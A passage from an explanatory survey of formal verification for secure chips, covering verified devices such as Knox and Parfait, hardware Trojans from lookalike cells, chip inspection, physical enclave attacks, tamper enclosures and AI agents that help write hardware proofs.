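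Athalye and colleagues verified three devices: a PIN-protected store for secrets, a password hasher and a token that generates one-time login codes. The most instructive bug was in the PIN device, which limits the number of wrong guesses. Its software reset the count to zero after a right guess and added one after a wrong guess, but it saved the increased count slightly later than it would have saved the reset. An attacker could enter a guess and cut the power between those two moments. A right guess would already have reset the count, but a wrong guess would not yet have been recorded, so the attacker could try every PIN. The device gave correct answers and recovered properly from power cuts, so proofs of those two properties would have missed the flaw.

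The proofs also revealed that a hash circuit could receive an unintended command just after startup, because it read the address wires before the processor had set them. In the login token, the compiler had reordered two writes, which could corrupt the saved data if the power failed between them. The token also used a division whose duration depended on secret data. Changes that removed such timing leaks and simplified the proof made the token 14% slower.

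The definition has two awkward requirements. The emulator must not have unlimited computing power, because it could then work out a signing key from public information, and a chip that leaks the key could still satisfy the definition. Knox does not check this requirement, so people must check it by reading the emulator. The specification must also be deterministic, which excludes devices with a true random number generator. Zhao (2024), an MIT thesis, proposes an extended definition for such devices.

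### Parfait

Knox compares the circuit directly with the specification, which is too large a step for public-key cryptography. A signature's specification is a few lines of mathematics, while the device runs optimised arithmetic for tens of millions of clock cycles. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024) with a framework called Parfait. They proved that Knox's kind of refinement can be chained, so if A reveals no more than B and B reveals no more than C, then A reveals no more than C. Their chain has five levels: the specification, an implementation in a language designed for proofs, C code, assembly code and the complete chip. Clock cycles appear only at the last level, so the proof of that step has to rule out every timing leak, whether from the program, the compiler or the processor.

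The last step runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side, with unknowns in place of actual data. Parfait has the solver compare them at short intervals, because by the end of the run the formulas would be too long to solve in practice. Suppose the assembly code has just computed 7 × x and the circuit has computed x + 2x + 4x. The solver proves that these are equal, and Parfait replaces both with a new unknown, y. Later formulas contain y instead of the calculations that produced it. A proof for the certificate signer needs hundreds of millions of such small queries.

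The table gives the number of lines in each device. The specifications exclude the definitions of standard cryptographic functions, and the times come from different computers.

| Device | Framework | Specification | Circuit | Software | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected store, PicoRV32 | Knox | 32 | 2,670 | 190 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher, PicoRV32 | Knox | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 1.3 hours |
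| Login token, PicoRV32 | Knox | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 52 minutes |
| Password hasher, Ibex | Parfait | 30 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| Certificate signer, Ibex | Parfait | 40 | 13,500 | 2,300 | 80 hours |
| Certificate signer, PicoRV32 | Parfait | 40 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 100 hours |

Once the framework existed, new devices took little human work. Writing and proving the password hasher took two hours, thanks to an existing verified cryptographic library. Moving from Ibex to PicoRV32 required ten new lines of proof and took another two hours.

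Parfait takes relatively little effort partly because it proves only that Ibex runs one particular program correctly and without leaks, not that Ibex follows the RISC-V ISA. The proof would miss a bug in an instruction that the program never uses, but the bug would be harmless until someone changed the program. Every software update therefore requires rerunning the proof, which for the certificate signer takes days of computation on a single processor core. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a device that seldom changes.

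The researchers also changed Ibex slightly. They removed its asynchronous resets, which the tool does not support, and replaced its multiplier with a simpler one. The device signs 1.1 certificates per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial HSMs, mainly because the verified compiler CompCert produces slow code.

Parfait has machine-checked proofs for most of its individual steps, but they are spread across several tools and connected only by a written argument. The compiler from the proof language to C has only a partial proof on paper. After VIPER, Brock and Hunt advised using a single logic from top to bottom, which would avoid these gaps. The light-bulb controller follows that advice, but its theorem does not cover timing.

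### Trusting only an encryption unit

A low-trust architecture leaves even less of the chip to prove. Tan, Fisseha and colleagues examine one called Sequestered Encryption in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023). The processor and all its software handle secret data only in encrypted form. To add two secret numbers, the processor sends both to a small unit that decrypts them, adds them, encrypts the sum with fresh random bits and returns it. The decrypted numbers and the key never leave the unit.

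The unit has no instruction for branching on a secret, because the processor's next step would reveal the secret. To pick the higher of two secret bids, a program sends them to the unit, which compares them and returns an encrypted answer. The program then sends this answer back with both bids, and the unit returns a newly encrypted copy of the higher one without revealing to the processor which bid won.

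Tan and colleagues proved by hand that if the unit meets certain conditions, no program, even a malicious one, can extract a secret. They then used the model checker Jasper to test whether information about the key or the decrypted data could reach the unit's outputs. Unmodified, this test would reject every design, because an encrypted result depends on the data inside it. The researchers therefore replaced each encrypted result with an arbitrary value during the test.

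Three sound versions of the unit passed in 0.1 seconds each, and the check caught all four versions with deliberate flaws within seven minutes. One flawed unit exposed results after only some of the ten rounds of encryption. Another multiplied faster when a number was zero. A third stored positive and negative results in separate caches, so an attacker could work out a number's sign from the timing of later instructions.

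The proof assumes that the encryption circuit is correct, that the random bits are unpredictable and that the key reaches the unit safely. It also covers only secrecy, so an untrusted processor could skip an instruction or swap two encrypted numbers, and the owner would receive a properly encrypted wrong answer. The approach is therefore attractive for computing on someone else's medical records but unsuitable for a guarantee processor, whose count of operations has to be right.

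### State explosion

A circuit with n bits of storage can have up to 2^n states. The basic encryption unit above has 6,544 bits in its registers, so it can have up to about 10^1970 states. Notary's memory alone has 1,048,576 bits. No computer could examine such a design one state at a time, a difficulty engineers call state explosion.

Both proofs succeeded because their tools did not need to search through the designs' possible states. In the encryption unit, Jasper only had to check that no path led from the secrets to the outputs once the finished encryptions had been replaced. In Notary, the solver represented each bit of memory as an unknown, which disappeared when the boot code overwrote the bit with zero. Size becomes a problem when a property depends on interactions among many parts of a design over time.

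Modular proofs limit those interactions. Ten blocks with 20 bits of storage each have up to 2^200 combined states, about 10^60. If each block is checked separately, there are only about 10 million states in total (2^20 per block), which a laptop can search. As in Kami and Fjfj, each block's proof relies only on short specifications of its neighbours, such as "never sends a second request before the first has been answered". Those specifications must also be proved.

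Kunz and Stoffel warn in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* that many security flaws arise where blocks meet. A weakness in one block may be harmless until another block or a particular piece of firmware uses it in an unexpected way. They would start from what an attacker can do and prove a security property of the whole chip, without first specifying every function of every block. Both helped develop UPEC, which works this way, so they have an interest in the argument. But UPEC has had some success at this scale. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* reports a new timing attack on Pulpissimo, an open microcontroller, and proves that a corrected version resists that class of attack.

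### What a full chip adds

Knox and Parfait leave out most of the difficult parts of a chip. Their devices have a processor, some memory and one slow serial connection. A chip that runs Linux needs nearly everything in the following table.

| Part | What existing proofs do about it | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and coherence | usually prove the protocol as a set of abstract rules | several cores change copies of the same data at once |
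| Interconnect | UPEC covers one class of timing leak on Pulpissimo | any block's traffic can delay any other's |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | seL4's proof assumes well-behaved devices; Knox and Parfait have none | a DMA engine can write to memory without the processor's checks |
| Debug port | the Ibex proof assumes that nobody uses it | its purpose is to bypass protection |
| Boot code | Notary and Parfait include it; seL4's proof starts after it | it runs before memory protection is in place |
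| Management firmware | proofs cover parts of some programs, such as ACE below | it often runs on separate processors, without public source |
| Several clocks | Notary, Knox and Parfait use a single clock | events have no fixed order |
| Bought-in blocks | a proof can treat their outputs as arbitrary | the supplier may not reveal the design |

Caches are difficult to prove correct because a single write involves several steps. Suppose two cores each hold a copy of the number 5 and one needs to change it to 6. It has to request permission, and the other core has to discard its copy and confirm this before the write can go ahead. Both cores may send requests at the same moment, or a third may request the number while the messages are still travelling. A proof must cover every order in which the messages can arrive. Both Granite and the multiprocessor proof by Lee and Kang replace the real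 memory system with an abstract model and leave this work for later.

Almost every method described so far assumes that the whole circuit moves from one state to the next in a single step, which isn't true of a chip with several clocks. Suppose a four-bit counter changes from 7 to 8, in binary from 0111 to 1000, just as a circuit on another clock reads it. That circuit may read each of the four bits before or after it changes, so the result could be any number from 0 to 15. Designers prevent this with counters that change only one bit at a time. A proof has to show that they did so wherever a value passes from one clock to another, or account for all the possible misreadings.

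When the design of a purchased block is secret, the prover can assume that the block might send any signals. If the rest of the chip stays secure even then, nobody has to trust the block. Tan and colleagues treat everything outside their encryption unit this way. This does not work when the chip needs the block to behave correctly, as Earl Grey needs the unpublished Analog Sensor Top to supply its random bits.

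### OpenTitan beyond Ibex

OpenTitan, a practical chip, is still far from having a complete proof. Parfait comes closest because it proves a whole device built around Ibex, but the rest of that device is 500 lines of the researchers' own Verilog, with none of OpenTitan's encryption accelerators, flash controller or alarm system. OpenTitan's public repository includes model-checking set-ups for a few smaller blocks, such as the interrupt controller and the block that connects internal signals to the chip's pins. Kunz and Stoffel consider this kind of single-block check insufficient.

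A theorem about Earl Grey as a whole would also need a specification, and 40 lines would not be enough. Earl Grey runs whatever firmware its owner has signed, so the specification would have to define what every permitted program may learn and change. A team could make the task easier by keeping the firmware fixed, as Parfait does, and writing a separate proof for each product.

### Chips as networks of firmware

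The gap is wider on the chips that usually run seL4. In their talk *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024) from ETH Zurich argue that operating systems still treat hardware as if one processor controlled some memory and a few simple devices, as in the 1970s. A modern system-on-chip contains many processors, and the kernel runs on only some of them. Their example is the i.MX 8X, from the same family as one of seL4's verified platforms. Several of its blocks run their own firmware, which the manufacturer supplies only as a binary.

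On such a chip, seL4's assumption about DMA devices amounts to trusting every binary that can access the kernel's memory, and the kernel's developers may not know which ones can. Suppose a block of memory is at address 0x2000 for the main processor and at 0x5000 for a small power-management core. The kernel's page tables restrict programs on the main processor but don't restrict the small core.

Meier and colleagues want to derive the trust relationships from a formal description of the hardware. They record which addresses each processor can use and where those addresses lead, based on the manufacturer's documentation and worst-case assumptions. For every pair of programs on the chip, a solver should show either that one cannot access the other's memory or that it can and must therefore be trusted. They are designing an operating system, Kirsch, to manage the whole chip on this basis, with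 seL4 controlling only the processors that Kirsch's developers can program.

In October 2024 their description language, Sockeye3, was still under development and did not yet model the IOMMU, the unit that restricts DMA. The criticism is consistent with seL4's theorem, which states the assumption openly, but it shows that a modest-sounding assumption can be very hard to satisfy. The remedy also depends on complete manuals, since the model would omit any undocumented path to memory. With a published RTL design, researchers could prove the address map correct instead of copying it from a manual, which is a good argument for opening the whole chip and not just the core.

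### A small monitor on a large chip

Another way to limit the work is to give one small program control over everything else. Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2025), mostly from IBM, describe such a program in *ACE*. Their open-source security monitor for embedded RISC-V systems keeps virtual machines (complete guest systems) separate from one another and from the hypervisor that manages them. Even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, it should not be able to read a protected machine's memory.

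The team simplified the monitor to make it easier to prove. It divides memory into a protected and an unprotected region once, at startup, while other systems move pages back and forth. A single call turns an ordinary virtual machine into a protected one, so an attacker cannot interfere with a half-finished machine. These choices waste some memory and cause a pause while the monitor copies the machine. Ozga and colleagues consider this acceptable for equipment that starts a fixed set of programs and runs them for a long time.

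The conversion call is the most dangerous part, because the monitor must read page tables that the hypervisor wrote. A malicious hypervisor could insert the address of another machine's protected page, and a monitor that didn't check the address would copy that page into the attacker's machine. ACE is written in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and it gives protected and unprotected addresses different types, so code that confuses the two does not compile. Each protected page also has a token that only one owner can hold, so the monitor cannot give the same page to two machines.

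Rust's guarantees do not cover code marked "unsafe", which a monitor needs for direct access to hardware. ACE has about 240 such lines out of 8,000. Ozga and colleagues use RefinedRust to translate the code into Rocq and prove that the unsafe parts behave safely whenever safe code calls them. By 2025 they had proved memory safety for core parts of the monitor, but not yet full functional correctness or the security properties that depend on it.

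Even a finished proof would assume that the hardware is correct and that hidden processor state is completely cleared at every switch. OpenSBI, a separate firmware library written without such proofs, runs with the monitor's full privileges, although the team hopes to replace or restrict it. ACE relies on a unit called the IOPMP to keep devices out of protected memory, but the team's test board doesn't have one.

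## Whether a proof about the design protects the manufactured chip

Even a proof of every block in OpenTitan would cover only the source code, not the manufactured chip. Sceptics argue that a determined adversary does not need a design error, because it is easier to tamper with the chip at the factory or attack it in a laboratory. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) disabled the privilege checks in a layout of Ibex, the core behind the Oxford proof, by swapping only two logic cells for two others that look the same under an electron microscope. The swap did not alter the source code, so every theorem about the code remained true.

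Engineers call a hidden malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan, and no update can remove it once it is in the chip. A semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to ACM Queue (2020), so many people have a chance to insert one.

### Why users cannot check a chip as they check a program

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer who once edited chip masks for a living, makes the general argument in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*. Someone who downloads a program can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single digit of the file changes. If the hash matches the one published by reviewers, the user has the same program the reviewers examined. The check takes moments, and the user can repeat it just before running the program.

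A chip has no hash that a buyer can check against the design. An expert can take a chip apart and compare it with the design, but this destroys the chip and doesn't verify any other. Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, compares buying a trusted chip to checking a file's hash on the server before downloading the file. Between the check and the use, couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers handle the device. An attacker can also buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop for the next customer. Software checks don't help, because the suspect chip computes the hashes.

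Huang concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware" when nobody has inspected the chip. A published proof does not change this, because the buyer still cannot tell whether the chip matches the proved design. In later work on inspection, Huang says that a published design helps inspectors a great deal, because without one they do not know what they should find.

He concludes from the argument that a device should be simple, that users should be able to check all of it, and that they should be able to seal it themselves afterwards. The check should include the keyboard and screen, because even a perfect processor cannot protect a password that the keyboard records.

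### From source code to silicon

The table follows a design to the customer.

| Step | What can go wrong | Best remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to SystemVerilog | tools read the language differently | a translator that proves its output | the meaning of the language |
| Synthesis into a netlist | the tool produces the wrong gates | verified synthesis or equivalence checking | small designs only, or trust in the checker |
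| Layout | a wrong connection, or a signal that arrives late | layout and timing checks, which an open design kit lets outsiders repeat | the accuracy of the factory's models |
| Memory and analog blocks | hidden functions, weak random bits | published designs, infrared measurement | most blocks are closed |
| Masks and manufacture | altered cells | electron-microscope inspection of samples | lookalike cells, and every chip outside the sample |
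| Packaging and delivery | a different chip under the same label | infrared inspection of the finished product | anything smaller than about a micrometre |

Several processor projects, including Granite, print their designs as SystemVerilog before handing them to ordinary tools. The printing program is short enough to read, but SystemVerilog is a problem because small details can change what the code does. Suppose register a holds 1 and register b holds 2. One line sets a to the value of b, and the next sets b to the value of a. With "nonblocking" assignments, both lines read the old values, so a ends up as 2 and b as 1. With "blocking" assignments, the second line reads the new value of a, so both registers end up as 2.

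Lööw (2025) found in *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* that the official Verilog standard defines nonblocking assignments twice, in pseudocode and in prose, and that the two definitions disagree. Almost all real designs would break if tools followed some of the standard's other rules exactly. Engineers can still use Verilog because they share an informal understanding of what it means. A proof about Verilog code therefore relies on a formal model of this understanding, and there is no official document to check that model against.

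### Getting the right gates

Researchers have found bugs in both open-source and commercial synthesis tools. *SynFuzz* (2025) detected ten previously reported translation bugs in Yosys, the open-source tool, while the netlists from Synopsys Design Compiler and Cadence Genus always matched the RTL design. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists several cases in which Xilinx's Vivado produced a circuit that differed from the source, including one involving nested comparisons.

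*Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) presents a synthesis tool that compiles a subset of Verilog to FPGA netlists, with a proof in HOL4 that the netlist behaves like the source. For the last step, which fits the logic to the FPGA's lookup tables, the tool checks each result instead of relying on a proof of the method. A solver compares each lookup table with the logic it replaces, and HOL4 checks the solver's answer. A theorem about the Verilog source then also holds for the netlist, and the Verilog language is no longer part of the trusted base.

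The tradeoff is that Lutsig produces less efficient circuits than Vivado. Lutsig needed 32 lookup tables to Vivado's 29 for a filter that averages four numbers, and 1,087 to Vivado's 59 for a small loop that adds up numbers. The 2021 version could not handle a design made of several modules, which excludes almost every real processor. *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development* (Lööw, 2022) addresses further Verilog features. Unproved tools still place the logic on the FPGA and connect it.

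Chip companies use equivalence checking instead. They let an ordinary tool produce the netlist, and then a separate program tries to prove that the netlist matches the RTL design. The seL4 team's check on GCC uses the same idea. Equivalence checking is easiest when synthesis keeps every register, because the checker can then pair up the registers and compare only the logic between them.

Optimisation tools often move registers, a change called retiming. For example, if two registers, a and b, feed an AND gate, the tool may replace them with a single register, c, placed after the gate. No register in the new circuit corresponds to a or b, so the checker must infer that c always equals a AND b. Seufert and Scholl (2026) explain in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* that if the tool also changes the logic that computes the registers' next values, the problem is, in the worst case,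 as hard as comparing any two sequential circuits.

Their checker produces a certificate that an independent program can verify, and they know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that produces one. Established checkers rework the circuits and pass them among several engines, which makes a single certificate hard to assemble. On retimed designs, the new tool was competitive with an established checker that gives no certificates, and it far outperformed rIC3, the model checker used in the Ibex proof.

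Certificates matter because failing to find a difference between two circuits doesn't prove that they are equivalent. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that WolFEx, an earlier research tool, reported two circuits as equivalent whenever its checker ran out of time without finding a difference. Multiplication is a common cause of such timeouts.

Lööw adds that a checker and a proof tool may both be correct but interpret Verilog differently, in which case their results do not combine into one theorem. Lööw's *The current state of Verilog semantics modelling in HOL4* lists a verified equivalence checker as work in progress. The FM9001 team avoided the issue in the 1990s by proving its theorem about the netlist itself.

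### Layout, bought-in blocks and packaging

A netlist does not include wire lengths, so a correct one can still fail as a physical circuit. At 50 MHz, a signal has 20 nanoseconds to reach the next register. If a long wire makes it take 21, the register stores the old value. *CktFormalizer* (2026), which combines Lean proofs with equivalence checks on RTL designs, leaves cell timing and the electrical side effects of wires to other methods. Companies check for these problems with timing analysis and a program that works out the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist.

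Both checks need the factory's data. Anyone can repeat them if the design kit is open, as it was for the Basilisk chip, but otherwise outsiders have to take the designer's word for the results. Neither check can detect changes made after the designer sends off the file.

Designers can try to leave a later attacker no room, for example by filling the empty spaces in a layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7 nm process and three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the most highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

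Bought-in blocks such as memories and analog circuits pose a different risk, because a proof can only assume that they behave as described. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* gives the example of a few kilobytes of extra memory, which would not noticeably change a chip's size or power use. If the memory responds only after a secret sequence of values, a program that scans every address will not find it either.

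Even the label on a finished product may be misleading. Huang once dissolved the casings of a batch of memory cards, all sold as the same Kingston product, and found a variety of chips inside.

### How well inspectors find altered cells

A chip's logic consists of thousands or millions of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for functions such as AND. Factories supply these cells as a library. To inspect a chip, laboratories grind or etch it and photograph it from the back with an electron microscope. The vias, tiny vertical connections, appear as bright dots, and each kind of cell has its own pattern.

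Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) summarises the best-known test of this method, carried out in Germany by Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues. The team could not alter finished chips, so one member secretly changed the design files for four chips in 40 places, and the others looked for mismatches with the chips. They found 37, and all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough to check by hand.

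Puschner's team thought that poorer images of such small features might explain the misses. Dorschel and colleagues examined whether the cells themselves caused the misses. They averaged many images of each kind of cell to remove noise, then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. Their similarity score is the share of dots that match, so a pair with 12 matching dots out of 16 scores 0.75.

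| Feature size | Changes missed in 2023 | Pairs of different cells with identical dots | Average similarity of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |

Most of the cells that look alike have opposite functions. An inverter turns 0 into 1, while a buffer passes 0 on as 0, yet at 28 nm some inverters and buffers have the same dots in the same places. The new method caught all the changes from the 2023 test, but the attackers in that test had not chosen replacement cells that resembled the originals, so a detection rate of 37 in 40 means little against an attacker who does.

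Dorschel and colleagues inserted Trojans into the Ibex processor by swapping logic cells in its layout, without moving any wires. In the 28 nm version, they made two swaps between inverter and buffer. In a 65 nm version, they made three swaps between XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are equal. Either set of swaps makes the privilege check always succeed, so any program can read protected memory. One person with access to the layout files could make these changes without the rest of the factory noticing.

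The researchers never manufactured these chips, but they had microscope images of nearly all the cells involved. The Trojans are also crude enough that a test program attempting a forbidden access would expose them at once. A version that waits for a secret trigger would pass such tests, but it would need many more altered cells, giving inspectors more to find.

The designer can fix this by telling the synthesis tool not to use any of the nine kinds of cell in the five identical pairs. An attacker can still insert such a cell, but it will no longer look like the one it replaces. On the 28 nm Ibex, this restriction increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%. Anyone with the factory's cell layouts could find the lookalikes without photographing a chip, which is a good practical argument for open design kits.

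An attacker could also alter the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing the shapes on the chip. Special imaging can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly across a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls it extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs.

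Inspection is also limited because it destroys the chip, so only a sample can be checked. If one chip in a hundred carries a Trojan, a random sample of 100 chips misses every Trojan 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 does so 5% of the time. Sampling is almost useless if the attacker alters only the chip meant for one customer.

### Inspection that leaves the chip working

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a partial check on a manufactured chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone infrared light through the back of a chip on its circuit board, and photographed the lowest layers of metal. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages for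 phones do.

Its main limitation is resolution. In one of Huang's images, each pixel covers 1.67 micrometres, while a logic gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images show blocks of memory and regions of logic but not individual gates. An owner could count the memories and measure the size of each to within a few rows. That would rule out the hidden kilobytes of memory described earlier, but it would not reveal the two altered cells in Ibex.

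To detect small changes, Huang proposes a self-test in which the chip computes a checksum from values left over from normal operation. A Trojan that fakes the right answer has to store those values too, which takes up space. He roughly estimates that storing a few bits at 28 nm would change several square micrometres of the chip, enough to affect the image. The 2015 study on Trojans raises the concern that the factory could also alter the test circuit. Huang argues that a good test would make any such alteration too big to hide, but he had not yet shown this on a real chip.

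Other non-destructive methods also have limits. One kind of X-ray imaging can resolve transistors, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building, and the chip has to be shipped there and back. Measurements of power or timing can reveal extra circuitry, but according to the 2015 study, they miss Trojans smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. On a chip with 10 million gates, a Trojan of about a thousand gates could go undetected.

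Inspection after purchase also depends on the seller. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* criticizes makers of security chips for giving users no way to tell a real chip from a fake. The Baochip-1x is an exception. *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* (bunnie, 2026) says the chip comes in a package designed for infrared inspection.

Until custom chips are easier to check, Huang prefers FPGAs. The owner can place the logic at random each time, so a factory cannot know which of the FPGA's cells will handle a key. The owner can also examine the configuration file as software. But FPGAs are expensive, and a processor on one uses more power and runs more slowly than the same design in custom silicon.

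If the design is secret, inspectors who have recovered every gate must still work out what the gates do. Tang and colleagues have largely automated one part of this work. Their system, in which a language model directs analysis tools, turned all 30 test netlists back into readable RTL code and proved each result equivalent to the original. In one case, the code was wrong until the model tested sums near a boundary. The circuit treated 511 as 511 but 512 as −512, so the sum had to be a signed 10-bit number. The method covers only circuits without storage, so it cannot yet handle a processor. If the design is published, inspectors can skip this work and compare the recovered gates with the design directly.

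### Attacks on a finished chip

An attacker who has physical access to a chip can attack it without having tampered with its manufacture. The proofs described so far model a circuit as a machine that moves from one set of bits to the next, and physical attacks exploit physical properties that this model leaves out.

Power analysis uses the current a chip draws. Changing a register from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits and takes slightly more energy than changing it to 0001, which flips one. Over many measurements, such differences can reveal a key. Huang mentions a published attack of this general kind on the encryption in the FPGA he uses. The attack needs full access to the device and about 24 hours to collect data from 1.6 million chosen messages.

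Designers can respond by splitting each secret bit s into two bits, a random bit r and s XOR r, neither of which reveals anything about s on its own. A proof can show that no single wire ever depends on s, but it has to model what happens within a clock cycle, because a wire may briefly carry a mixture of the two bits before it settles.

Fault injection makes a chip compute incorrectly. Petrie and Aarne describe a common version in which the attacker replaces a device's firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. An unprotected device can then accept unsigned firmware. A guarantee processor's update rule could fail in this way even with a perfect proof. Duplicate cores such as Earl Grey's help if the fault affects only one of them.

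Rowhammer, the bit-flipping effect that also voids seL4's guarantee, can be exploited without lab equipment. In 2015, Google researchers used an ordinary program to flip bits in page tables and gain control of a Linux kernel. The attack worked even though the processor followed its ISA exactly, because the memory did not keep the values the processor had stored.

### Server enclaves and the memory bus

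In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, the protected areas in server processors that are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The hardware cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the other two. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5.

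The processors encrypt everything they send to memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose 0 at some address always becomes Q7 and 1 becomes K2. Someone who sees Q7, K2 and Q7 again knows that the value changed and then changed back, and after enough observations can work out secret data. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys a processor uses to certify that a genuine enclave is running. An attacker with such a key can issue false certificates. Battering RAM instead redirects memory accesses, so the processor reads old or substituted data.

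Intel's first enclaves used counters to prevent replays, but only for a small region of memory. The server versions dropped this protection to cover much more memory. Because the weakness was a design decision, a proof that the chip followed its design would not have exposed it. An attempt to prove that data stays secret from an attacker who controls the memory wires would have failed. Tan and colleagues' encryption unit adds fresh random bits each time it encrypts a value, so equal values look different.

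Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. This matches their documentation and may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the data centre's guards. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) had already noted that blockchain projects that use enclaves must rely on cloud companies to guard them and must also trust the chip manufacturers. Excluding physical attacks would not work for an AI agreement between states, because the party under suspicion owns the data centre.

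### Enclosures

Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responding ones, which act when someone tries to, usually by erasing the device's keys. A typical tamper-responding design wraps the device in a mesh of fine wires carrying a current. If a drill breaks a wire, a battery-powered circuit wipes the memory.

Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on what the state has promised. It is enough if the state only has to show what its accelerators have done, because a broken seal reveals the cheating. But a state that has promised what they will do in the future might leave the agreement and break the seals openly. In that case, Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure permanently disable the accelerator.

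A response like that must almost never go off by accident, since each false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. The enclosure also has to let heat escape and allow repairs. Putting the guarantee processor on the same chip as the accelerator would make the signals between them harder to intercept. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

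There is little public evidence of how strong enclosures are. The US standard FIPS 140-3 has four levels for cryptographic devices, and the highest requires a device to respond to penetration from any direction. A certificate means that a device passed a laboratory's tests, but a state can spend far more than a laboratory on breaking in. Petrie and Aarne expect states to defeat today's best enclosures. Huang claims only that nobody should be able to borrow his own FPGA device for a few hours and extract the keys without leaving obvious damage.

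### What a proof takes off the inspector's list

Supporters of proof reply that inspection and enclosures cannot replace it either, because they don't catch design flaws. An inspector can confirm that a chip matches its layout, but the layout may contain bugs. IBM's 4758, a cryptographic processor for banks, had a tamper-responding enclosure with the highest rating of its time. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge showed that a flaw in the commands its banking software accepted let them extract keys without touching the enclosure. A proof of secrecy for the whole device, like the proofs for Knox's devices, should have exposed the flaw.

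A proof can also reduce the area that needs protection. The proof for Tan and colleagues' encryption unit holds whatever the rest of the processor does. Inspectors who care only about secrecy could therefore focus their microscopes on the unit and its connections, and designers could ban lookalike cells there first. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added a wire out of the unit, because the proof covers only the outputs in the design. Knox's model lets the attacker control every input wire, so the cable and the host computer need no guarding. The chip itself still needs guarding, because the model does not include a needle on an internal wire or a sudden drop in voltage.

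Dorschel and colleagues rank the physical measures partly by cost. They would begin with signed design files, strict access controls and a record of every change, then exclude lookalike cells and run routine electrical tests. Electron-microscope inspection costs much more, and they would reserve the most advanced imaging for products whose security needs justify the expense.

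## The cost of proof and what AI agents have changed

Even people who accept the limits of a proof about a design often object to the work it takes. seL4's first proof took 11 person-years, and few people have the training to write one. Hardware proofs have taken less work but cover less. Avra Cohn spent six months on one step of the VIPER proof and never finished the next. The security proofs for CHERI-MIPS took around three person-years, and they cover an ISA, not a circuit. The Ibex proof took a student and several colleagues three summers, and it leaves out multiplication and division.

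Chip companies already spend a lot looking for errors in other ways. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. In a 2024 industry study, teams at their peak averaged over 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spent about half their time on verification, so the equivalent of roughly 20 out of 26 people were doing verification. Most of them rely on simulation, which cannot show that no bugs remain. An expensive proof could therefore still be worth buying, if a company could find people to write and maintain it.

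Most of the work in a proof goes into lemmas and invariants. A wrong lemma only wastes time, because the proof assistant rejects any argument that depends on it. This suits AI agents, which are language models that can edit a proof, run the checker, read the error message and try again. By late 2026, agents had written large proofs about hardware and the software that runs on it.

### An out-of-order multiprocessor

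Lee and Kang, from the Korean university KAIST and the AI chip company FuriosaAI, used AI agents in their work on a processor with any number of out-of-order cores. They proved in Rocq that the processor follows a RISC-V specification in which each core executes one instruction at a time, in program order. They describe this as the first such proof for an out-of-order multiprocessor that tools can turn into a circuit.

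Shared memory makes even the specification difficult. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One core stores 1 in x and then 1 in y, while another core loads y and then x. The second core can get 1 for y and 0 for x, even though x changed first, because an out-of-order core may load x before both stores and y after them. RISC-V allows this result, but it does not allow a core that loads the same address twice to get the new value first and the old value second.

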